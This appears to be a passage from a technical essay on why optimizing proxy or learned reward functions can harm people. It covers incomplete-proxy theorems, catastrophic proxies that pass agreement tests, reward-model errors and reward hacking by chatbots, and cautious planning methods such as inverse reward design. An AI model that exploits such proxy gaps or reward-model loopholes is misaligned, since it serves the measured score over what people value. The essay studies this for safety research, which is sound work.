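Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has one fixed proxy and no uncertainty about what people value, so applying their result to an agent with a posterior over values requires a small inference beyond the paper. If every candidate utility function with positive probability omits an attribute, the posterior-mean utility omits it too. If that mean is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute that at least one of these candidates includes, it meets the paper's definition of an incomplete proxy. Theorem 1 then implies that if the agent's optimization converges, the omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound.

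The condition that the average must increase in every listed attribute is stronger than necessary. Step 3 of the proof needs only one attribute j that uses the shared budget and always raises the average, because the agent can then increase j with whatever budget it takes from the neglected attributes. The result still holds if the candidates disagree about whether a second attribute is good or bad, or if their weights on a third cancel.

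It is the combined list that counts, so having many hypotheses can help. Suppose one candidate mentions crops and industry, another crops and the river, and another industry and the river. Each is incomplete, but their average mentions all three, and Theorem 1 no longer implies that anything has to reach its minimum. (A variable that the average does mention can still end up there, as the river did when the true function had a probability of 40%.)

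Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, makes a similar reduction when no evidence can resolve the uncertainty, averaging over the possible objectives to get an equivalent problem with one definite objective. Russell adds that this is invalid if the agent can still get evidence about the true objective. An agent that expects to learn more may ask questions and avoid irreversible steps, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot starts optimizing at once. But evidence can't add an attribute that none of the candidate objectives mentions, so learning can only delay the loss of a neglected variable or change which attributes gain from it.

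The result can also hold when the consequences of actions are uncertain. Neth shows in an appendix that the model still works if each number in a state stands for the expected amount of an attribute. This assumes that people care only about those expected amounts and not, for example, about whether two attributes are likely to fall at the same time.

### Neth's criticism of compactness

Together, the two theorems seem to support the conclusion that maximizing an incomplete proxy is bad, because it minimizes the unmentioned attributes and minimizing them is bad. Neth accepts Theorem 1 but doubts that compactness is the right support for the second claim.

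Compactness doesn't guarantee that people end up worse off than they started. Neth's example with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 satisfies compactness, yet the result depends on where the world starts. Maximizing x lowers true utility from 6 to about 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if the world starts at (2, 2). People gain in the second case because y reaches its lower bound of 0 before the loss in y outweighs the gain in x. Theorem 2 shows only that a low enough bound would have turned this gain into a loss, and actual bounds may not be that low.

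Compactness also rules out any utility function that is bounded below. If true utility never falls below some number u, the set in the theorem is the set of all states with C(s) ≤ 0. This set isn't compact, because you can keep lowering attributes forever without exceeding the budget. Neth illustrates the problem by replacing x + y, which satisfies compactness, with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which squeezes all values into the range between 0 and 1. The new function doesn't satisfy compactness, even though it ranks every pair of states exactly as x + y does and maximizing x from (3, 3) still leads to a worse state.

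Part of this is unavoidable, because if there is a limit to how bad things can get, no theorem could show that optimization pushes them past it. Neth's objection is stronger against treating Theorem 2 as a general explanation of why proxies fail, since proxies can do harm even when the harm has a limit.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements for compactness. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state where true utility is at its maximum, some unmentioned attribute is above its lower bound. When this condition holds, Theorem 1 implies that the state where proxy optimization settles is never the best feasible state. Neth supports the condition by comparing the attributes to parties bargaining over fixed resources, where a good bargain would probably give something to at least one of the parties without a representative.

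Minimal Balance is a weak requirement and supports only a weak conclusion. The example satisfies it because true utility is highest at about (3.32, 3.32), but people who start at (2, 2) still gain from optimizing the proxy.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some unmentioned attribute be above its lower bound in the starting state, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound be worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this condition implies that optimization will eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start. In the example, the best state with y = 0 has a true utility of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for people who start at a utility of 6 and fails for people who start at 4.

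| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True utility at the start | 6 | 4 |
| True utility after maximizing x | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Minimal Balance | holds | holds |
| Actual Balance | holds | fails |
| Loss compared with the start | 1.75 | −0.25 (a gain) |
| Loss compared with the best feasible state | 2.40 | 2.40 |

The recommender that starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) also satisfies Actual Balance. With any one attribute at zero, the other three can add up to at most 17.3, which is less than the starting total of 18. This is why every incomplete proxy in that table ended in a loss. In the water example, true value can be at most 12 when the river is empty, compared with 20 at the start.

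Neither condition depends on the exact numbers in the utility function. Actual Balance still holds under any rescaling that keeps the order of states the same, including one that makes utility bounded. According to Neth, if people could discover and maximize the true utility function by giving up some utility, doing so would beat maximizing the proxy as long as they gave up no more than the loss in the last row of the table, which is 2.40 here.

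Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since Theorem 1 shows only that the attribute reaches its minimum, and Actual Balance adds the assumption that this is worse than the present. Neth defends it by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and that things are often the way they are for a reason even when nobody has measured it. This seems right for attributes such as breathable air, but much less so for attributes that people would barely miss. However, the condition only has to hold for one unmentioned attribute, so the more a proxy leaves out, the more likely it is to omit something essential. The condition is also less plausible if the present is bad, as with the start at (2, 2), because then even a lopsided improvement may be worth having.

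Nobody can check Actual Balance directly for a variable that nobody has thought of.

### Pressure without an explicit budget

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without dividing the world into attributes. They assume that the vast majority of possible outcomes are worth close to nothing and that the present is worth much more. They compare two agents that know nothing about what people want. One also knows nothing about its environment, so its behaviour leaves things roughly as they are, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there. The other is highly capable and maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images. It might rearrange the whole world to score well, and the result would almost certainly be one of the nearly worthless outcomes.

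A real proxy lies somewhere between a random function and the true one, depending on how much information about people's values the designer has put into it. Marklund and colleagues find conditions under which virtually any fixed objective that judges outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies a prohibitively large amount of information. Catastrophe here means falling below a threshold that lies between what the two ignorant agents achieve. They also show that an agent with the right degree of limited capability does some good, which resembles the rising part of the curve in the recommender example.

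Their argument appears to cover a posterior-mean utility too, although they don't discuss one. They prove that a proxy built from a fixed-length message can't carry more information about the true values than the message has bits. An agent computes its posterior mean from the evidence people have given it, so averaging can't add information that the evidence lacked. How worrying this is depends on the assumption that nearly all outcomes are far worse than the present, which is like Actual Balance applied to the whole world.

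A complete list of attributes would remove the pressure that Theorem 1 describes, but it wouldn't make a proxy safe. Cross and colleagues find a condition under which there are catastrophic proxies that depend on every attribute. They also give a simpler example in which an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. The AI and people give the same ratings to three of the four settings: 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The fourth setting makes the trains crash. People rate it at 0, but the AI rates it at 1.0, so a strong optimizer chooses it. This is an existence result. It shows that a proxy can match people's ratings of most states and still be disastrous, but it doesn't show that such proxies are common, and in that respect it is weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result.

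## Why can hypotheses that fit familiar states fail without limit in new ones?

In the railway example, the AI's utility function included both switches, so no variable was missing, but it was wrong about only one combination of their settings. People's choices among familiar states constrain only what a hypothesis implies about those states. The kind of function the designer allowed determines what the hypothesis implies about an unvisited region.

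As with the flooding fields, the agent gets a warning if its hypotheses conflict in new states, but not if they all extend the familiar pattern in the same wrong way.

### Features that always moved together

Suppose every option the agent has offered gave crops and industry equal amounts of water, so that x = y. A weighted sum w₁x + w₂y then equals (w₁ + w₂)x, and the person's choices can reveal only the sum of the two weights. The candidates 2x + y and x + 2y both equal 3x, so they predict every choice equally well and the choices don't change the prior odds between them. But at (12, 0, 0), where x = 12 and y = 0, 2x + y gives a score of 24 and x + 2y gives 12.

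When rewards are linear in the features, the predicted choice between options A and B depends on w only through w·(φ(A) − φ(B)). If some direction u in feature space is perpendicular to every difference φ(A) − φ(B) in the evidence, adding any multiple of u to w changes none of the predictions. In the example, u stands for more weight on crops and equally less on industry. Suppose u has length 1 and the prior gives the weight along u a standard deviation of τ, independently of the other directions. It is still τ after a million answers. For a state that lies t units out along u, the candidates' scores have a standard deviation of at least τt.

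The error in the average can grow without limit here. If the evidence shows that the weights add up to 3 and the prior treats the two features alike, the average weights are 1.5 and 1.5. But the true weights might be 4 and −1, in which case the average counts each unit of water for industry as a gain of 1.5 when it is really a loss of 1. The spread of the candidates also grows with distance from familiar states, so an agent that checks the spread has a warning, as the robot in *Inverse Reward Design* does when it meets lava. The agent can also ask for a choice between (5, 3, 4) and (3, 5, 4), which immediately begins to separate the candidates.

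Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, describe an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. They note that examples identify a linear function uniquely if the features have full rank, meaning no feature is always a fixed combination of the others.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a single variable x is the amount of some good thing, such as parkland. The true value of x units is 10x/(10 + x), which rises and levels off towards 10. Each unit costs 0.5. All the evidence lies between x = 0 and x = 1, and every candidate hypothesis about the value is a straight line through the origin.

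The curve is nearly straight over that range. The best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.93 and stays within about 0.02 of the curve. We assume that the posterior over slopes has a standard deviation of 0.02, which about 75 evenly spaced measurements would produce if each had noise of 0.1.

| x | Predicted net value | True net value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 ± 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1.72 ± 0.08 | 0.86 |
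| 10 | 4.3 ± 0.2 | 0 |
| 100 | 43 ± 2 | −41 |
| 1000 | 430 ± 20 | −490 |

The true net value is highest at x = √200 − 10, or about 4.1, where the slope of the curve, 100/(10 + x)², equals the cost of 0.5. Past x = 10, people are worse off than at x = 0. At x = 1000, the prediction is wrong by 920, or 46 of the agent's standard deviations.

The true value never exceeds 10, so the line overestimates it by at least 0.93x − 10. This error grows in proportion to distance, without limit. The agent's spread, 0.02x, grows in proportion too, but it is far too small. The predicted gain is 21.5 times the spread at both x = 10 and x = 1,000,000, so the agent is equally confident at both distances. Stopping would be better only if the line's slope were below 0.5, which is more than 21 standard deviations below the agent's mean.

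An agent that maximizes the posterior mean goes to the largest x it can reach, because 0.43x rises without limit as x grows. In general, an optimizer picks the state with the highest predicted utility. Each prediction is the true utility plus an error. If true utility has a modest ceiling and the error doesn't, the highest predictions will be in states with huge positive errors.

The direction of the error matters more than its size. Suppose the candidates had been quadratics, ax + bx². The best fit to the same evidence is about 0.997x − 0.088x². At x = 1000 this predicts a net value of about −87,500, a far larger error than the straight line's. But an agent that maximizes the predicted net value stops at x ≈ 2.8, where the true net value is 0.79, close to the best possible 0.86. When a hypothesis underestimates value, people lose only what the agent misses by staying away.

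With enough measurements between 0 and 1, the agent could notice that the straight line is wrong. At the same noise level, 75 measurements are too few to detect the curve. Roughly 900 would begin to show it, and a check on how well the hypotheses fit, like the one Bobu and colleagues gave their robot, could detect the misfit. Even then, the agent would learn only that the line is wrong, not what happens at x = 1000.

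Adding the true curve to the list may not solve the problem either. The curve and the line are almost indistinguishable between 0 and 1, so limited evidence leaves their odds near the prior odds. If the true curve has probability p, the average still rises forever when 0.93(1 − p) > 0.5, which holds for any p below about 46%. At least the candidates now disagree, by more than 900 at x = 1000.

### How far can hypotheses diverge once they agree on the evidence?

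How far such hypotheses can fail in new states depends on which functions the agent considers. Two straight lines that differ by at most 0.01 between x = 0 and x = 1 can differ by at most about 20 at x = 1000. Two quadratics that agree as closely over the same range can differ by at most about 80,000. Continuous functions in general have no such limit, because a continuous curve can pass through any finite set of points and then rise to any height.

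Restricting the set of hypotheses can therefore make extrapolation defensible. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) derives limits on how fast prediction errors grow as a physical model moves away from its training region. The limits depend only on the set of hypotheses and on where the training and new data lie, so computing them doesn't require correct answers from the new region.

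Restricting hypotheses about values in the same way reduces the real error only if the truth comes close to satisfying the restriction. An agent that assumes straight lines would calculate a maximum error of about 20 at x = 1000, but its actual error is 920. A richer set of hypotheses gives a looser limit and more disagreement, which here would be much closer to the agent's real situation.

### What can a test rule out?

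One response is to test whether the agent's estimates are calibrated before trusting them. A forecaster is calibrated if about 90% of the things it gives a 90% chance turn out to be true. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski accepts that calibration helps with the tendency to overestimate the best-looking option, because an agent can learn to correct its high estimates after many of them turn out too high. But calibrated learning guarantees accuracy only eventually, so "extreme values that you've rarely encountered would remain a concern". Suppose the agent with the straight lines has made 10,000 well-calibrated predictions for x between 0 and 1. Its record would not show that a visit to x = 1000 would be disastrous, and one such visit would barely change the record.

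Cross and colleagues study a more favorable case, in which the tester samples the whole world and not just its familiar part. In their finite model, all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and researchers deploy an agent if its utility function g differs from people's utility function f on at most a fraction β of all states. The proxy g is catastrophic if expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as optimization power grows, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimization.

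Suppose people rate no state as perfect and don't rate all states the same. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can then pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. Copying f and changing the worst state's rating to 1 produces such a proxy. With a smaller β, the test would accept only f itself. The railway junction has four settings, so a catastrophic proxy can pass if β is 1/4 or more. With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, and an AI could agree with people on more than 99.9999% of them and still prefer the crash.

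The result is slightly less severe if people rate some states as perfect. If m states are rated 1 and f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least (m + 1)/|X|. The proxy must also downgrade all m perfect states, because otherwise an optimizer might choose one of them. So people who would be happy with many outcomes can tolerate more disagreement.

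In a continuous world, no such threshold exists. The states are now points in an n-dimensional cube, and the utility functions are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. The tester draws states from a probability density and accepts g if the probability that g and f differ by more than α is below β. Theorem 5.1 states that for every f, and for all α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes. The proof builds one with a thin spike:

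1. Choose a worst state b, where f(b) = 0.
2. Trim f so that it stays between λ and 1 − λ, where λ is α/2 or 1/4, whichever is smaller. No ordinary state now has a value of 1, and the trimming changes f by less than α.
3. Within a small distance δ of b, replace the function with a cone that rises to 1 at b. Add a second cone elsewhere that drops to 0, so that the new function still covers the whole scale.
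4. Make δ so small that the tester's chance of drawing a state inside either cone is below β.

The new function passes the test, but its only maximum is now b, the worst state for people, so a strong enough optimizer pushes the world towards b.

For example, let f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, with α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and uniform sampling. A spike of width 0.003 at x = 0 is thin enough, and a tester who draws 200 random states will miss it more often than not. The spike has to be very steep in one dimension but not in many, because even a ball of radius 0.1 takes up less than a billionth of the volume of a ten-dimensional unit cube.

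Like the railway example, this shows only that such a case exists. Cross and colleagues describe their spiked proxy as not particularly natural, and they expect that the most natural proxies to pass a strict test would be well aligned. To calculate how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy, you would need a prior over the proxies it might produce. A prior that favors simple functions is an obvious choice, but the probability it assigns to any particular function depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

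Averaging shrinks spikes that the candidates don't share. If ten equally probable candidates each have a spike at a different bad state, their average at any one of those states is only about 0.15, too low for an optimizer to choose that state. But a spike that all ten share stays at full height. A preference for simple functions would exclude most spikes, but it wouldn't have helped with the parkland, because the disastrous hypothesis there was a straight line.

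### How neural networks extend a pattern

Designers usually learn complicated reward functions with neural networks, which can fit almost any curve within their training data but lose this flexibility in new regions.

Xu and colleagues studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at the edges, which must become linear far enough out. They showed that this happens quickly. For two-layer networks in an idealized limit of infinite width, they proved that the slope along any direction from the origin settles to a constant, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the distance. In experiments with various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the networks' predictions outside the training range almost perfectly. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic,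 cosine and square-root functions.

A ReLU network could therefore learn the parkland curve perfectly up to x = 1 and still fail beyond that point. The curve's slope at x = 1 is about 0.83, and a network that continued at that slope would predict a net gain of about 330 at x = 1000, where people actually lose 490.

The same networks did well when the true function was linear, but only if the training data covered enough directions. Errors were much larger when one feature was fixed in training, or when some features were always negative. Covering enough directions is a stricter requirement than full rank, because a network, unlike a linear function, can change slope from one region to another.

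Smoother units don't remove the problem. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports measurements showing that a GELU network diverges in both directions, even though a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, grows linearly on one side and fades to zero on the other.

Giving the network the right features does help. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares two networks that learn sin(x) between −π and π, one given x itself and the other given sin x and cos x. Their training losses are indistinguishable, but for the second network every new x lands on the same circle as the training inputs, so it never has to extrapolate. In the parkland example, a linear reward would be correct everywhere if the designer supplied 10x/(10 + x) as a feature.

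But the designer has to know which features to supply, and can't learn this from the training data. A ninth-degree polynomial matches sin(x) to within 0.007 between −π and π, but reaches about 1,450 at x = 10. If the data had come from that polynomial, the sine and cosine features would have produced the wrong answer there.

### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

Chatbot developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training answers and on the optimized chatbot's answers. Optimization can lead the chatbot to use lengths, formats and loopholes that were rare in the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats reward hacking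 as decision-making with a misspecified model, and warns that accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee good behaviour after optimization.

Reward models can lose accuracy even when nobody is optimizing against them. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on human preferences, then used it as a teacher to label data for a larger model. They tested the larger model on other datasets about the same broad quality, helpfulness or harmlessness. In one case it beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset its training data came from, but by only 0.52 on another. Keeping the larger model's internal representations close to their original state improved transfer. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, though one model trained this way still did worse than its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset. The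 test answers came from ordinary datasets, so these shifts are mild compared with what an optimizer can produce.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched an unusual region in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The tokens included word fragments, emoji and bits of code, and numbered about 128,000 for some models and 256,000 for others. The rankings differed substantially, even between models from the same developer. One model put "pathologist" among its lowest-scoring answers, close to "killers". Such disagreement can help an agent that can compare several models, though the models also shared some biases.

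Whether the errors of reward models grow without limit is less clear. Developers usually penalize a chatbot for moving too far from the original, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the effect of this penalty depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning extreme ones are very rare, relaxing the penalty can lead to arbitrarily high true utility. If they are heavy-tailed, some chatbots can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models measured in the paper looked light-tailed, which is some evidence against runaway errors in those models, but future sources of reward may differ.

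### Bounded utilities and default values

In the parkland example, the predicted value could rise forever. Suppose instead that every candidate's predicted value stops rising at 20. The agent now chooses x ≈ 21.5 and expects a net gain of about 9, but causes a loss of about 4 instead of 490. With a cap of 5, it would choose x ≈ 5.4 and get a true net value of 0.81, which is nearly optimal. The evidence between 0 and 1 gives no reason to prefer one cap to the other.

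Layer normalization, a common step that rescales the numbers inside a network, can limit the network's predictions on inputs far from the training data. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, a single such step anywhere keeps the average prediction (over random starting weights) bounded for all inputs. Without it, some training sets make the predictions grow without limit. In their experiments, the predictions of ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of normalized networks soon levelled off. The guarantee depends on how training works, because other normalized networks fit the data equally well and have no such bound.

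A bound on utility limits the numerical size of a mistake, but the mistake can still be the worst one possible. All the utilities in the theorems about agreement tests lie between 0 and 1, and catastrophic proxies still exist. If 0 stands for human extinction, a loss of at most 1 can still mean extinction.

Predictions could instead return to a default value when x is far from the data. If the predicted value of parkland fell back to 0 soon after x = 1, the agent would predict a net value of −500 at x = 1000 and stay near familiar states. It would give up roughly half of the achievable benefit, since the net value at x = 1 is 0.41. The default also has to be low enough, because the agent would seek out novelty for its own sake if the default were higher than the value of anything familiar.

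Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that many networks already do something like this. As images or texts became less like the training data, predictions often moved towards a constant, close to the best prediction possible without using the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed terms dominated the output. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the straight-line results of Xu and colleagues, who scaled inputs up along a fixed direction. Kang and colleagues tested complex inputs that differed from the training data in other ways, such as sketches instead of photographs or reviews by different customers.

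Kang and colleagues used this tendency to make an agent cautious. It earned 1 for classifying an image correctly, lost 4 for a mistake, and got 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming a class at random is −3.5, so an agent whose predictions return to the average will abstain. Their agent abstained more often as the images became noisier, while a standard classifier almost never did.

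However, the tendency failed on images that the researchers had altered to fool the network. Those images produced stronger internal signals than normal ones, and the predictions moved away from the default. The tendency also failed when a network that estimated people's ages was given faces covered in speckled noise. The network predicted higher ages, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An optimizer for predicted utility searches for inputs of this kind, so a default that works on randomly chosen new states may not work on the states the optimizer picks.

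An agent can also build the default into its beliefs about errors. In one simulation in *AISC team report*, true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and each action's estimate has its own unknown amount of noise. The expected true value rises with the estimate at first, then falls back to the prior average of 0 for very high estimates, because an extreme estimate is more likely to come from a noisy measurement than from a very good action. An agent with these beliefs avoids the actions with the highest estimates. But it needs correct beliefs about the noise, which are hard to get in an unvisited region.

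The prior can instead make uncertainty grow faster with distance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, examined ReLU classifiers with a probability distribution over their weights. Far from the data, the average output and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so confidence levels off and may stay above that of a random guess. The parkland agent had the same problem because its ratio stayed constant at 21.5. Kristiadi and colleagues add a term whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, which brings confidence down to an even split between the classes.

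If the parkland agent added a standard deviation of 0.02x^1.5, its prediction at x = 1000 would change from 430 ± 20 to about 430 ± 630, and the true value of −490 would be unsurprising. But this extra uncertainty helps only an agent that takes the spread into account. The mean is still 430, so an agent that maximizes the posterior mean would still go to x = 1000.

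## When does caution about disagreement help?

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a method that works out what a robot should be uncertain about, then applies a decision rule that responds to the spread of the robot's hypotheses. Several later methods build on it.

### A written reward as evidence

In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function, tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and is satisfied. Later the robot encounters lava, which she never considered and so never penalized. A robot that optimizes her function as written may drive through it.

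Under inverse reward design, her function is evidence only about what is good on her training maps. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the weights Alice wrote, and φ̃ the average feature totals (steps on dirt, steps on grass and so on) of the routes that w̃ produces in the training environment. The probability that she writes w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the true weights:

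P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over the behaviour φ that each reward function she could have written would produce.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, 6 steps over grass or 8 over dirt, and Alice can write only two functions, one leading to each route. She writes the one that leads to the dirt route. If the true penalty is 2 per step on grass and 1 per step on dirt, the routes' penalties total 12 and 8, and with β = 1 she makes that choice 98% of the time. If the penalty is 1 per step on both, she makes it only 12% of the time. Her choice therefore multiplies the odds that grass is worse by about eight.

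The reward function the designer wrote does not change the odds between a lava weight of −100 and one of +100. No training route crosses lava, so the lava entry of φ is zero for every function she could have written. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w), so the robot's belief about it stays at the prior. If the prior is flat, every lava weight remains equally likely.

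Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either with a random sample of functions or by treating Alice's function as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces. The more the robot trusts her as a designer, the larger β is.

### Choosing the best worst case

The robot is now uncertain about what lava is worth. But if it maximizes expected reward, it still plans with the mean, which, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, ignores the uncertainty they "have worked so hard to achieve". If the prior on lava is symmetric around zero, the average weight is zero and the robot still drives through the lava.

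In risk-averse planning, the robot draws a sample of weight vectors from its posterior and looks for the route with the highest score under the worst of them. It can take the worst case once for the whole route or separately at each time step, which is more cautious. Suppose a plan raises a river by one unit in spring and lowers it by one unit in autumn, and the robot can't tell whether the weight on river water is +3 or −3. Under either weight the two changes cancel, so the worst total for the whole route is 0. If the robot takes the worst case separately for each season, it scores each change at −3, for a total of −6, even though neither weight makes both changes harmful.

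In their comparison, the step-by-step version was substantially more robust. They suspect the reason is that the robot has only a sample of its posterior. The whole-route version avoids several unfamiliar terrains only if a single sampled weight vector rates all of them badly. If there are five such terrains, and an independent half of the samples rates each one badly, only one sample in 32 rates all five badly. The step-by-step version needs only one bad rating per terrain, and these can come from different samples.

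Worst-case planning also needs a baseline from which to measure gains and losses. Adding a constant to a feature changes each hypothesis's scores by a different amount, which doesn't affect choices based on the average score but can reverse choices based on the worst score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two actions whose features have been shifted so that the second action's are all zero. The second action then scores 0 under every hypothesis. The first has a worst score below 0 unless every hypothesis prefers it, so the shift alone makes the robot nearly always take the second.

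They tried three baselines. One sets the value of the starting state to zero, so that a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Another sets the value of the average training features to zero, so that the robot falls back on the kind of route it would have taken in training. The third compares each route with the alternatives available under the same hypothesis. The training baseline did best, which they attribute to the similarity of their test and training maps. They expect the right choice of baseline to depend on the situation.

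### Lavaland

The test maps, called Lavaland, were grids with a target and consisted of 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot's route touched lava.

In the easiest version, the robot had a feature that indicated lava, but the training maps never activated it. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that optimized the written reward literally could mistake this lava for the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognized. In both versions, the cautious robot ended up on lava less often than the literal one.

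The harder versions had no lava indicator. Instead, the robot observed 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells. The cautious robot again mostly avoided lava, with results close to those in the easy versions. Lava's numbers differed from those of the familiar terrains, so reward functions that fitted the training maps equally well could still assign it different rewards.

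In the other version, the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then assigned rewards to the labels. All the methods did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, and because it classified each lava cell separately, there was a good chance that it would label at least one as a target. Inference was also harder for the cautious robot because the classifier's output is a nonlinear function of the 50 numbers. The robot had to find a linear reward that reproduced the behaviour and work out how uncertain to be about it.

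### A river whose weights cancel

An agent that maximizes the average still picks (12, 0, 0) in the version of the water example where each of the three hypotheses has two equally likely copies, one with a river weight of +3 (fish) and one with −3 (floods).

An agent that judges each split by its worst case, measured as a change from the starting split, stays at (4, 4, 4). If it moves k units out of the river, crops and industry gain k under the x + y hypotheses, but the copy in which fish have value subtracts 3k, so the worst case is a net loss of at least 2k. If it adds k units to the river, the worst case is a loss of at least 4k, under the copy in which floods do harm. Moving water between crops and industry also makes things worse under either 2x + y or x + 2y.

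| Rule | Allocation | Value if the truth is x + y + 3z | Value if the truth is x + y − 3z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | (12, 0, 0) | 12 | 12 |
| Highest worst case, raw scores | any split of 12 between crops and industry | 12 | 12 |
| Highest worst case, change from the start | (4, 4, 4) | 20 | −4 |

The second row shows the baseline problem. With raw scores, an empty river gets zero under every hypothesis, and any water in it lowers the plan's score under the flood hypotheses. The supposedly cautious agent therefore drains the river completely.

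The method in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) would make the same mistake here. In that paper, a simulated ground robot learned from human demonstrations. If the demonstrations leave the weight on some terrain too uncertain, the robot gives that terrain the lowest weight on its list, and otherwise it uses the average. The robot avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three tests. The rule suits this problem because the robot can usually drive around a given terrain, which makes the lowest weight the cautious one. Applied to the river, it would pick −3 and remove all the water.

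Even the right baseline does not protect a variable that no hypothesis gives weight to. With the original three hypotheses, none of which gives any weight to the river's loss, the worst-case agent still takes all 4 units.

### Confident hypotheses that are all wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, they say that if Lavaland's terrain were described by amounts of red, green and blue, a linear reward would be unlikely to represent the true reward well.

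In the pictures, the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Pure yellow is red plus green, so any linear reward must give the target the combined value of lava and grass. If the target is worth 1 and grass is worth −0.2, lava must be worth 1.2. Every hypothesis that values the familiar terrains correctly therefore assigns lava a higher value than the target, and a robot that plans for the worst case among these hypotheses would drive into the lava without detecting any disagreement.

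*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result in simulations. The true reward contained products of pairs of features. An agent that wrongly assumed a linear reward became confident about the weights but did badly in new environments. Its confidence came from ruling out other linear rewards, all of which were also wrong.

### What caution costs

A cautious robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar "giant pot of gold" as readily as it would avoid lava. In the water example, if floods are the real problem, staying at (4, 4, 4) gives −4 when another option would have given 12.

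The problem gets worse as the agent adds hypotheses. When it measures the worst case as a change from the present, it rejects any change that even one hypothesis rates as a loss. The three hypotheses about crops and industry were already enough to block every transfer between the two. Armstrong hoped to secure realizability by making the set of candidates enormous, but a worst-case agent with that many candidates may find no acceptable action.

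Milder rules ignore the least likely objections or weigh them against the average. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of such a rule. A robot knows the reward of every tile on a small grid except one, which lies on a short cut to the goal. Its prior for that tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, and the single demonstration it sees fits either route. When the robot plans with the posterior mean, the short cut is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so it takes the short cut. If it instead plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of the short cut drops to 2.7 and the robot takes the detour.

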